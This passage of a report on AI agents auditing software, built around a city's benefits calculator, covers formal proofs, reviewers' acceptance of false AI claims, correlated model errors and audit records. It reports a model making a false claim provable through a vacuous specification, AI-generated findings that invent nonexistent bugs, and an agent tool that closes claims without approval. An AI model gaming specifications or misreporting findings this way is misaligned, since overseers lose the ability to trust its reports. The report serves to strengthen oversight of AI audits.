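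Their solution is a harness that can turn its input into any legal series of calls to the library, so that a proof covers every program that uses it properly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges, since proofs about arbitrarily long series of calls are harder. Someone also has to decide which calls are legal. For example, reading from a closed stream may crash, but that is the caller's fault. Lim and colleagues had agents extract these rules from the code and documentation, and checked the harnesses by hand. An auditor with a stripped binary would have to extract the rules from the code alone.

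Another problem is that a city's calculator would probably run on an ordinary x86 processor, and the city couldn't recompile the program for RISC-V without the source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about complete runs of an x86 Linux program, including the standard library glibc. The proof also establishes limits on what the program can output. A claim that nothing else leaves the calculator would need a theorem of this type.

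The proof assumes one particular processor model, because glibc runs different machine code on different processors. On a server with a different processor, the program might run instructions that the proof doesn't cover. On the assumed model, glibc's function for comparing two texts has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. The theorem also assumes that requests to Linux for memory always succeed and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, which excludes a lot of server software.

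### The Miden audit

Trail of Bits, a security company, used proofs as one of several methods in an audit of the Miden virtual machine. Miden runs a program and produces a cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly, so other people don't have to repeat the computation. Its core library is written in Miden's own assembly language, which the auditors had never seen and which had almost no tools.

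Dahlgren (2026) reports in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* that the team spent the six months before the review having agents build an editor extension that explains each instruction, a decompiler, a static analyzer and a model of the virtual machine in Lean. The team limited the decompiler to the part of the language it could translate correctly. Agents repeatedly compared its output with the original assembly for randomly chosen procedures, and the team turned each error into a permanent test.

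The tools found a serious flaw in the library, which used a value supplied by the person running the program without checking it. An attacker could have used this to forge signatures and steal money from other people's accounts. Dahlgren credits such findings to the tools in general, so the flaw isn't evidence for proofs in particular. Separately, the Lean model led to 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, which cover a large part of the core library. Those proofs are about the model, so they apply to Miden only if the model executes each instruction as Miden does.

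### A verified program that crashed

In lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, two bugs turned up just outside the proofs. One of its main theorems is that for any data d of less than a gigabyte and any compression level k,

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a Claude agent's attack on a copy of the program, lean-zip, without its theorems or documentation. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But it could crash the program with a 156-byte ZIP file. The file's header gave the size of the compressed contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory. No theorems covered the code that reads these headers.

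The same kind of file exposed a bug in the Lean runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

The theorem above also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, while an attacker would send a file made some other way. A program that copied its data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy the theorem too. The agents proved other properties, including some about the compression format, but a buyer who saw only this theorem could easily overestimate it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different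 things. A vendor who uses the phrase should be able to produce the theorem, its assumptions and a list of the code it covers.

### When a model writes the specification

If an agent writes the specification as well as the proof, it can prove something true but irrelevant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. One model had to translate the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the claim becomes provable. In an audit, a theorem that the calculator pays correctly "for every valid file" would be just as uninformative if the agent had defined "valid" so that no file qualifies.

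The description of the program can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially returned the published description of the general method Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by having a conventional program generate each theorem from the machine code.

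People make mistakes in specifications too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a specification that a person wrote in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents work through the benchmark and found that 80 of the 161 specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

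The agents' own specifications looked much better. In a single run with some guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 97.5% of the problems, GPT-5.4 for 87.0% and Kimi K2.5 for 76.4%. Over all its runs, Claude reached 98.8%. The scores would have been far lower under CLEVER's own rule, which requires the agent to prove its specification equivalent to the human one. Claude did this for 35% of the problems in the guided run.

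The higher figures are probably somewhat generous. The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work for errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. The problems are short and come from an old public benchmark. Sosso and colleagues also count a specification as valid if it is one defensible reading of the description, even if the human author chose another. This matters for a benefits rule because "claimants over 65" could refer to a person's age on the day of the application or the day of the payment, and the city has to decide which.

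### Claims that can become theorems

Memory safety is the easiest property to specify because it means the same thing for nearly every program. Most other audit claims need a definition specific to the program. In the table, f and g are claimants' files.

| Audit claim | As a theorem | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator never writes outside its buffers | For every input, each write stays inside its buffer | Nothing specific to benefits |
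| Nothing in the file except income leaves | If income(f) = income(g), then sent(f) = sent(g) | A list of what counts as sending |
| Payments follow the published rules | pay(f) = R(f) for every valid f | The rules written as an exact function R |
| The calculator treats claimants fairly | None yet | A definition of fairness |

The second row is the absence claim that no list of addresses could establish. If two files with the same income always lead to the same messages, the messages can't depend on anything else in the file. Everything outside the file, such as the clock and the vendor's replies, has to be the same in both cases. A proof would also rule out implicit flows, but it would cover only the calculator, not other programs that handle the same data.

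The third row would expose the code 77 rule. But many of the rules that software should follow aren't written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Such bugs seldom cause the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can't reveal them until someone has written down the rule they break.

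Fairness has several possible definitions. A city could require that two claimants whose files differ only in nationality receive the same payment. This is a precise property that someone could prove. A calculator that pays less in certain postcodes would satisfy it, even if nearly everyone living there had the same foreign nationality. The city could instead require equal average payments for each nationality. But those averages depend on who applies, so a proof about the program alone can't establish that they are equal. Choosing between these definitions is a legal and political decision.

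### When a proof attempt fails

Trying to prove a program correct is a good way to find bugs, because the proof must cover every case. Category Labs used this method to find bugs in the Monad blockchain that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. But a failed attempt doesn't always mean there is a bug, because the agent may not have found the right invariant or may have run out of time. In CLEVER, even where the human specification was sound, the three agents failed to produce a program with a proof for 8% to 32% of the problems.

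The theorem may also lack an assumption. Nobody can prove from `copy_name` alone that it never reads past the end of a name, because the function doesn't guarantee that `len` is right. If every part of the calculator that calls it passes the true length, the program is safe, and the proof will work once the theorem assumes this.

Sosso and colleagues had their agents report these situations separately. An agent reported FAIL if its attempt was incomplete and ISSUE if it believed that an error made the task impossible. To report an ISSUE, it had to give an argument or a counterexample. Auditors could adopt the same rule. An engineer can run the original program on a counterexample and see whether it misbehaves. If the agent has no counterexample and no argument that someone else can check, the report should list the claim as unproved.

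## Whether human reviewers catch the auditor's mistakes

Most audit reports contain claims that nobody has tested or proved. The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the report before anyone acts on it. This protects a city only if its engineer understands each claim well enough to see what would make it false, has time to check it, and is willing to overrule the agent. In experiments, people have often accepted false claims about programs far smaller than a benefits calculator.

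### Analysts with and without AI help

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied how people reverse engineer binaries with help from language models. They first surveyed 153 practitioners who already used such models. About 68% found them occasionally useful, 25% highly useful and 7% unhelpful. Most (64%) had models summarize functions, but only 17% used them to look for vulnerabilities.

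Forty-eight of the respondents then analyzed RPC and Secrets, the two binaries that Doria and colleagues later gave to AI agents. Half called themselves experts and had an average of six years of experience, and the other half called themselves novices and had an average of two. Each person had AI help on one binary, chosen at random, and none on the other. The help came from 2024-era models such as GPT-4o, which could summarize a function, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions. Nobody could run the binaries. The recordings cover more than 109 hours and 1,517 requests to the models. Two researchers scored each person's written explanation from 0 to 8, and the team divided each score by the time taken.

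With AI help, the novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of 99% based on the unrounded averages. They no longer differed significantly from the experts, although that doesn't prove the groups were equal. The gain is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the novices' unaided average as 0.06.

The experts showed no significant change. They spent less time on functions containing standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, and more on two custom functions. An engineer reviewing the benefits calculator would probably also spend less time on standard algorithms and more on custom code, such as the code 77 rule.

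With AI help, the average number of names, types and comments in people's decompiled code also rose, from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. People who added more of these by hand understood the programs better, but no such relationship appeared for the ones the models added. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to an idea of what the function does, though people who understood more may also have had more to write down. If Basque and colleagues are right, a reviewer who receives a finished report with every function already named misses some of the work that produces understanding.

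A programming experiment supports the same conclusion. Oertel (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found that participants solved comprehension tasks 20% faster on code they had written than on code they had generated with a model. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

In the reverse engineering study, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained at least one mistake about what the program does. Ten came from people with AI help and ten from people without it, so AI help didn't make mistakes more common. But only people with AI help described things that didn't exist. Three of them each reported a buffer overflow in a different function of RPC after a model had suggested one. They still believed the claim after spending more than three times as long as average on those functions. A reviewer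 who could run the program might have disproved it by trying to trigger the overflow.

People who more often asked the models to find vulnerabilities tended to score lower, though people who were already struggling may have asked more. EURECOM, one of the institutions involved, states in a summary that AI suggestions led people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. The paper doesn't support that figure, since half of the explanations with mistakes came from people working without AI.

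### Wrong claims that look right

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often people accept a false claim about code. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a function's result, so it is much like an audit claim. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions written by a language model. The assertions were about 26 short Python functions, with one correct and one incorrect assertion for each function.

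One function, `common`, takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns their shared elements in order and without repeats. These are its two assertions, where `ret` is the returned list:

```
correct     all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
incorrect   ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                           if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The second assertion keeps the repeated element from the first list, so it compares this result with [1, 1] and wrongly reports an error. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognized it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong.

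Across all the functions, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and recognized 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to recognize one. More experienced programmers did no better.

Suppose a reviewer with these success rates checks an audit report of 200 claims, ten of which are false. The reviewer would accept about five of the false claims and reject about 50 of the 190 true ones. Of the accepted claims, 3.5% would be false, compared with 5% before the review. Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, so a reviewer who expects few errors might reject fewer claims, both true and false.

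Trust in AI explains only part of this result. For another function, `match_parens`, 82% of participants spotted the incorrect assertion, but only 18% recognized the correct one. Some assertions are hard to judge, and because a model had written all of them, the experiment can't separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of trust in AI.

Researchers have studied trust in automated aids for decades under the name automation bias. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, people accept an aid's errors and also miss what it fails to flag. An audit report can therefore make a reviewer less likely to find problems the report omits. In a controlled study described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI-written reviews shifted expert developers' attention as they reviewed code. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved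 no time. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for when a label attributed the code to a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors in such code.

In the assertion experiment, written explanations did not improve people's accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged less accurately than with a complete explanation, yet felt more confident than people who had no explanation. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier evidence that even incorrect explanations make people rely more on AI recommendations. These findings matter for a city official who can't read code and has only the explanation to go by.

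The city could ask a second agent to review the first one's report, but language models also defer to findings they are given. *Trusting the Tool* tested AI auditors that receive results from conventional analysis tools, and found that they accept a false guarantee of safety more readily than a false alarm. The second agent should therefore have to find its own evidence for any claim that something is safe.

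### How GitHub checks its reports

GitHub Security Lab uses AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. An agent first divides a project into components and records what each is for and who can send it input. A model then suggests problems that a component of that kind might have. In a separate step, the model checks each suggestion against the code, after being told that there may be nothing to find. A researcher checks the suggestions that remain.

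GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the numbers for a set of about 40 projects.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| The model suggests possible problems | 1,003 |
| The model examines them and marks some as vulnerabilities | 139 |
| The team removes duplicates | 91 |
| Researchers reject those they can't reproduce | 71 |
| Researchers reject those of low severity | 19 |

As with the curl reports, most findings (78%) described something real, but far fewer (21%) mattered. Researchers therefore checked almost five findings for each one they kept.

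All 20 false alarms came with sound evidence, and the researchers could trace each one to the right place in the code. Some were wrong because browsers block the attack, and others because the agent overlooked one of several login checks. A reviewer who only confirmed that the quoted lines exist would have accepted all 20.

The researchers found it hard to believe a correct report about Rocket.Chat, a messaging program. The agent reported that anyone could log in to one of the program's services with any password. The code started the password check but didn't wait for the result, and JavaScript treats a pending result as true. The researchers confirmed the flaw by logging in to their own copy of the service with arbitrary passwords.

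*Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, according to Peter Stöckli, a researcher at the lab, the team still validates every report by hand before sending it. Each report includes a working demonstration of the problem, and developers fix 95% of the problems reported. This is good evidence that few false alarms get past the researchers, but it doesn't show how many of the 864 suggestions that the model itself dismissed were real vulnerabilities.

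Larger searches need the same filtering. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

### The cost of checking 200 claims

The time needed to check a full report depends mostly on what counts as checking a claim. The table uses two measured times and the one hour assumed earlier for verifying the code 77 rule.

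| Kind of check | Time per claim | 200 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one assertion about a short function (Kaufman and colleagues) | 133.5 seconds | 7.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| An expert's total time in one function (Basque and colleagues) | 297 seconds | 16.5 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Finding a rule in the binary and testing it | 1 hour | 200 hours | 20 hours |

The quickest check takes about one working day, but it missed half of the incorrect assertions. The most thorough check takes five 40-hour weeks, which is still not enough time to verify some claims that something is absent.

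A reviewer with less time can check a random sample. If 5% of the claims are false, the chance that 20 random claims include at least one false one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Suppose an audit makes 200 claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, and a reviewer checks 20 of them at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (If exactly ten of the 200 are false, it is 66%, because the reviewer never draws the same claim twice.) But the reviewer also has to recognize the false claim. If that happens only 49% of the time, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.49)²⁰, or about 39%.

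If a reviewer checks 20 claims and finds no errors, that is weak evidence that the rest of the report is right. Even with a perfect reviewer, the 95% upper bound on the share of false claims is 14%. If one of the 20 is false, the 95% interval for that share is about 0.1% to 25%. A perfect reviewer would need to check 59 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim when 5% are false.

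The city also learns little about any particular claim from a sample. The statement that only income data leaves the calculator has a one in ten chance of being among the 20. If the report contains ten absence claims, the sample will include none of them about a third of the time. The engineer should therefore check every claim the city intends to act on, then draw a random sample from the rest. The engineer should count the two sets of results separately, because the claims the engineer picked may be unusually easy or hard. The engineer should draw the sample only after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't put extra care into those claims.

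The city can also test the engineer who reviews the report. Before the review, a colleague could add ten false claims to the report, for example by changing an address or reversing a condition, and keep a list of them. If the engineer finds only four, the colleague has good reason to doubt the engineer's approval of the other claims.

### Reports that take less time to check

An agent can save a reviewer much of this time by making each claim specific. Cloudflare's Bourzikas, quoted in CyberScoop, calls AI tools' tendency to report speculative findings "ruinous" when people have to dismiss each one. GitHub requires its agent to cite the exact file and line for each piece of evidence and include the relevant code. For a stripped binary, the equivalent is an address and the instructions there. A further step rejects any report with missing or inconsistent information, because gaps often mean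 the model has made something up.

For one type of browser vulnerability, the agent lists reasons why an attack might work or fail and leaves the decision to the researcher. When a researcher rejects a finding, the team records why, and the agent can use that reason in later reviews. GitHub says these practices have worked for its team, but they haven't had a controlled test like the one for the explanations.

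In the assertion experiment, participants tended to do better when they could compare an assertion with the function's description one condition at a time. An agent could also split the code 77 claim this way, giving one address for the instruction that reads the code, another for the comparison with 77 and a third for the division by two. An engineer could then see which part is wrong, if any.

In follow-up interviews, participants often looked for a counterexample to an assertion, but usually only after they had begun to doubt it. A report could prompt that search by stating what result would refute each claim, such as equal payments for two files that differ only in code 77.

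## What an overseer needs besides accurate findings

Suppose every claim in an audit report on the benefits calculator is true of the file that the agent examined. A city official who wants to act on the report needs more than that. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Every claim in the report is true of the audited program.
2. The audited program is the one that the city runs.
3. The auditor was independent.
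4. The scope of the audit covered the official's question.
5. Someone else can repeat the work.
6. Therefore the official may rely on the report.

The report can be entirely right and still useless if the city runs a different program from the one audited, or if the official has a different question from the one the report answers. Independence and repeatability matter because the official usually can't tell whether the report's claims are true and needs grounds for believing them. The official would have little reason to believe a biased auditor whose work nobody can repeat, even if the auditor were right.

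### Is it the same program?

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and the function's designers intended it to be infeasible to find two files with the same hash. If the hash in the audit report matches the hash of the file on the city's server, the two files are almost certainly identical. MD5, an older function, doesn't offer this assurance because researchers have shown how to construct different files with the same MD5 hash. A vendor could use that method to send the auditor a harmless version and the city a harmful one with the same hash.

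The city's engineer should compute the hash with the city's own tools, since a program built to deceive can display any number on its information screen. The comparison also has to include the libraries and the settings file, which may contain the address of the server that receives claimants' data.

If the auditor examined source code, someone also has to show that the city's binary was built from it. Newag's statement about "the source code we have" left this gap. Reproducible builds can close it. *Lila* (2026) defines a build as reproducible if the same source code, compiled in a defined software environment, gives a bit-for-bit identical binary on different machines and at different times. Many ordinary builds fail this test for harmless reasons. For example, if the compiler writes the current time into the file, two builds made a minute apart have different hashes. Developers can remove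 such differences, or they can explain and document them, an approach that *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) calls accountable builds. An explained difference is weaker evidence than a matching hash, because someone has to judge the explanation.

An overseer also needs someone to rebuild the software. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that users gain nothing from reproducibility until independent verifiers compare their own builds with the distributed files, and that very few such verifiers exist. F-Droid, a catalog of open-source Android apps, has one. According to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a separate server tests apps after publication and logs the date, the outcome and any errors, although F-Droid can exempt apps that take too many resources to build. A vendor that won't show the city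 its source code could let a laboratory rebuild the calculator and publish only whether the hashes match.

A matching rebuild doesn't show that the source code or the compiler is harmless. A compromised compiler could insert the same backdoor each time, and everyone who used it would get the same hash. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) therefore recommends combining reproducible builds with bootstrappable ones, in which people build the compiler from simpler tools they can inspect.

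A signed build record takes less work to check than an independent rebuild. The service that compiles the program lists the hash of the source code, the build instructions and the hash of the resulting binary, then signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from that service and that nobody has altered it since. But an attacker who controls the service can sign a false record, and the signature will look valid. An independent rebuild could reveal that the record is false.

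Even if the audited code exactly matches the running program, it may stop matching at the next update. If the vendor updates the calculator every month and the city audits it once a year, the report describes the running program for about one month in twelve. Auditing only the changed code takes less work but can miss how a change affects the rest of the program. For example, the line `out->report(line)` in the calculator's code runs whatever function a table contains. An update to the table can make that line send identity numbers to a new destination, even though the line itself hasn't changed.

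A server can change the program's behavior without an update. Suppose the calculator fetches a rate r from the vendor's server before each payment, so that the payment for a file f is g(f, r). An audit of the binary covers g, but the vendor can halve r overnight without changing any hash on the city's computers. Claims proved for every r still hold, such as a claim that the program sends out nothing except income. A claim about the amounts paid depends on r, so to rely on it the city would need an audit of the server, or a contract that fixes the rate and a log of the server's replies to enforce it.

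### Who chose the auditor, and which report?

A vendor can pay for several audit runs and show the city only the most favorable report, without influencing any single run. If an agent misses the code 77 rule in half of its runs, independently each time, four runs have a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of producing at least one report that omits the rule. Everything in that report may be true. The city should therefore commission the audit itself or insist on seeing every run, and the auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result.

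Hiring a second auditor protects the city less than it may expect, because two auditors with no connection to the vendor can still make the same mistakes. Let each miss a given problem with probability m, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two auditors each miss half the problems, the probability that both miss a given problem is 0.25 when their misses are independent and 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 when their misses have a correlation of 0.6. Out of 100 problems, the second auditor finds on average 25 that the first missed in the independent case, but only 10 in the correlated case. The second auditor misses 80% of the problems the first missed when their misses are correlated, compared with 50% when they are independent.

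A correlation of about 0.6 between models' misses is realistic for current models. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models review 265 real code changes, each containing a known vulnerability. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3, which come from three different companies, missed 58, 63 and 67 of them. All three missed the same 27, compared with about 3.5 expected if their misses were independent. All eight models missed 23, where independence predicts fewer than one. GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol both missed 59, compared with 28 expected by chance, a correlation of ρ = 0.56.

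Some of these vulnerabilities may be harder to find, which would still reduce the value of a second auditor. But the AI model that graded the reports may have wrongly rejected the same correct answers from several models, in which case the true overlap would be smaller.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar figures on another task, choosing the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. The value of n equally correlated judges, measured in independent ones, is

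n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between judges, three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine older models from seven model families and found they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote of all nine did no better than the best single model, except in one comparison, where the difference was small enough to be noise.

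Picking the most accurate models can make their errors overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones, but on one of the two datasets, majority votes were more accurate with just the three leading models from different companies.

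Redundancy helps somewhat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that agents had written from one specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance, often because several agents had made the same geometrical mistake. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

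A second model may also help because it is more capable rather than because it is independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But two reviews by the stronger of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair.

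A different kind of check is often more useful than another opinion. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability and a single test refuted it. Changing the software an agent runs in can also help. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's specialized security software, it found six of the vulnerabilities that all eight models had missed. But the six reports containing them each listed 14 to 32 findings, which someone would have to check.

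### Did the audit answer the question?

Agents can find real problems that are unrelated to what the overseer wants to know. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), an agent reported genuine security issues, with file names and line numbers, but not the one recorded in the company's security ticket. Someone who judged the report by the accuracy of its findings would have considered it a success.

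Human auditors also limit their scope in ways that a reader can overlook. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to have independent audits. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) omits every obligation for which there was too little evidence to reach any level of assurance, so an obligation's absence from the report doesn't mean that X complied with it. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, auditors also base their criteria on the platform's own internal benchmarks, though they may comment on the choice. If the calculator's vendor set a benchmark of "payments match our design document", and the document included code 77, an auditor could correctly report that the program passed.

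The official should write down the question before the audit starts, in terms of what the program does to people. "Does anything except the published rules change a payment?" would cover code 77, but "Is the program secure?" probably wouldn't.

### Repeating the work

Running the same agent again seldom gives the same report, and may be impossible once the company withdraws the model. Other people can still recheck a claim if they have the program and the claim's witness. If the claim is that something is absent, they can use the proof or the list of dismissed data flows in place of a witness.

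Song's own records show how easily this evidence is lost. For 360 of 900 review sessions, Song had only the findings an agent had transcribed into files, without the model's original output. In one group of sessions, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song couldn't confirm that they came from genuine reviews and excluded them. Another 14 sessions had crashed or returned unreadable output, and the scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing. The same mistake in a software audit would make a failed run look like one that found no problems.

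### Reasonable and limited assurance

Professional auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, for example that the calculator follows the published rules in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept a higher risk of error, and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the calculator breaks the rules.

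DSA audits must reach reasonable assurance, which the EU regulation describes as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the audit left no misstatement undetected. The regulation doesn't give a probability, and a probability alone wouldn't be enough. If one program in 100 has a backdoor, an auditor who does nothing can be 99% confident that any given program has none, and a clean report from an agent that misses half of all backdoors adds little to that confidence. The level of assurance should therefore depend on how likely the auditor's work was to reveal a problem. On that basis, an unchecked clean report from an agent supports limited assurance at most.

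### What the law provides

The DSA's audit duty applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37 bars auditors whose fee depends on the result, and those who have recently sold the platform other services related to the audited matters. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. These audits concern legal duties, such as assessing risks to users, and needn't examine all the code. The rule doesn't cover a supplier of benefits software to one city.

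The EU AI Act gives regulators limited access to source code. Article 74(13), which activemind.legal reproduces, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The national authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and testing or auditing based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An audit report that lists unresolved questions might help an authority meet the second condition. The authority must also keep the code confidential, so it should be careful about sending the code to a commercial model on someone else's servers.

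Software that decides who is eligible for public benefits can be high-risk under the Act, but only if it is an AI system. A calculator that executes rules written by people probably isn't one. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most high-risk duties would begin. The European Commission's *Article 74* page refers readers to the Digital Omnibus, a package proposed in November 2025 that would postpone these duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses like benefits decisions. An authority has to confirm which date is in force before making a request. Source code obtained this way still needs a reproducible build to connect it to the binary in use.

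The most relevant 2026 guidance on AI-produced audit evidence, the UK Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, concerns financial audits. It advises firms that rely on an AI tool's output as evidence to consider how much evidence they have and how good it is, as well as whether the output is reliable. It describes testing and certifying a tool for a particular use, including unusual cases, and suggests recertifying it if an update materially changes its performance. In one example, a tool summarizes a company's board minutes with references to the original passages, and the auditor still reads the minutes.

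The guidance also suggests having one model review another's work, because their biases may differ. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code that models had written. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Before relying on a reviewing model, a firm should measure what it adds by testing it on cases with known answers.

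### The minimum record

An AI-produced audit should leave at least the following.

| Item | Why an overseer needs it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the program, libraries and settings, and of any source code used | To check whether the report applies to the software now running |
| Servers and other outside components that affect the result | To know what could change the program's behavior while the hashes stay the same |
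| The exact question, the standard of comparison and everything left out | To avoid reading silence as a clean result |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and a list of all runs, including failed ones | To detect a vendor that shows only its best report, and crashes counted as clean |
| The model version that actually ran, the agent software, instructions, effort setting and limits | To judge which measured error rates apply, since each of these can change them |
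| The full log of tool calls and their output | To see what the agent examined and recover evidence that its summary omits |
| For each claim, the witness or other support, and a result that would refute it | To let someone recheck the claim without repeating the whole audit |
| For each claim, whether anyone tested, proved or reviewed it, and who | To separate checked claims from the agent's unsupported statements |
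| Detection and false alarm rates for this kind of claim, or a note that nobody has measured them | To calculate how much an alarm or a clean report should change the overseer's opinion |

Software outside the agent's control should log the audit as it runs, because an agent that compiles its own log afterward can leave things out or invent them. The auditor should then sign and date the complete log and give a copy to someone other than the vendor. If the log contains trade secrets or claimants' data, the auditor can publish a hash of it and keep the contents confidential. A court that later receives the log can recompute the hash to check whether anyone has changed the contents.

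## When the audited software is an AI system

Suppose the city adds an AI agent to its benefits software to read and handle claimants' letters. An engineer could check the hash of every file and read every line of code and still not know how the agent will treat someone who missed a deadline by one day, because that decision isn't written in the code.

### What the code permits and what the model does

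The model inside the agent is a set of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training code and training data produced those numbers. Ordinary code around the model gives it tools, checks permissions, keeps the log and filters its inputs and outputs. The central part of that code for the city's agent might look like this.

```
TOOLS = {"read_file": read_file,
         "draft_letter": draft_letter,
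         "close_claim": close_claim}

def step(weights, text):
    name, args = run_model(weights, text)
    if name not in TOOLS:
        return "not allowed"
    log(name, args)
    return TOOLS[name](args)
```

An auditor can learn a lot from these lines using methods that work for any program. The model can choose among only three tools, and the program logs each choice before the tool runs. Both statements are true for any weights and any text, so they would remain true if the vendor replaced the model. The auditor can also see that `close_claim` runs without a caseworker's approval.

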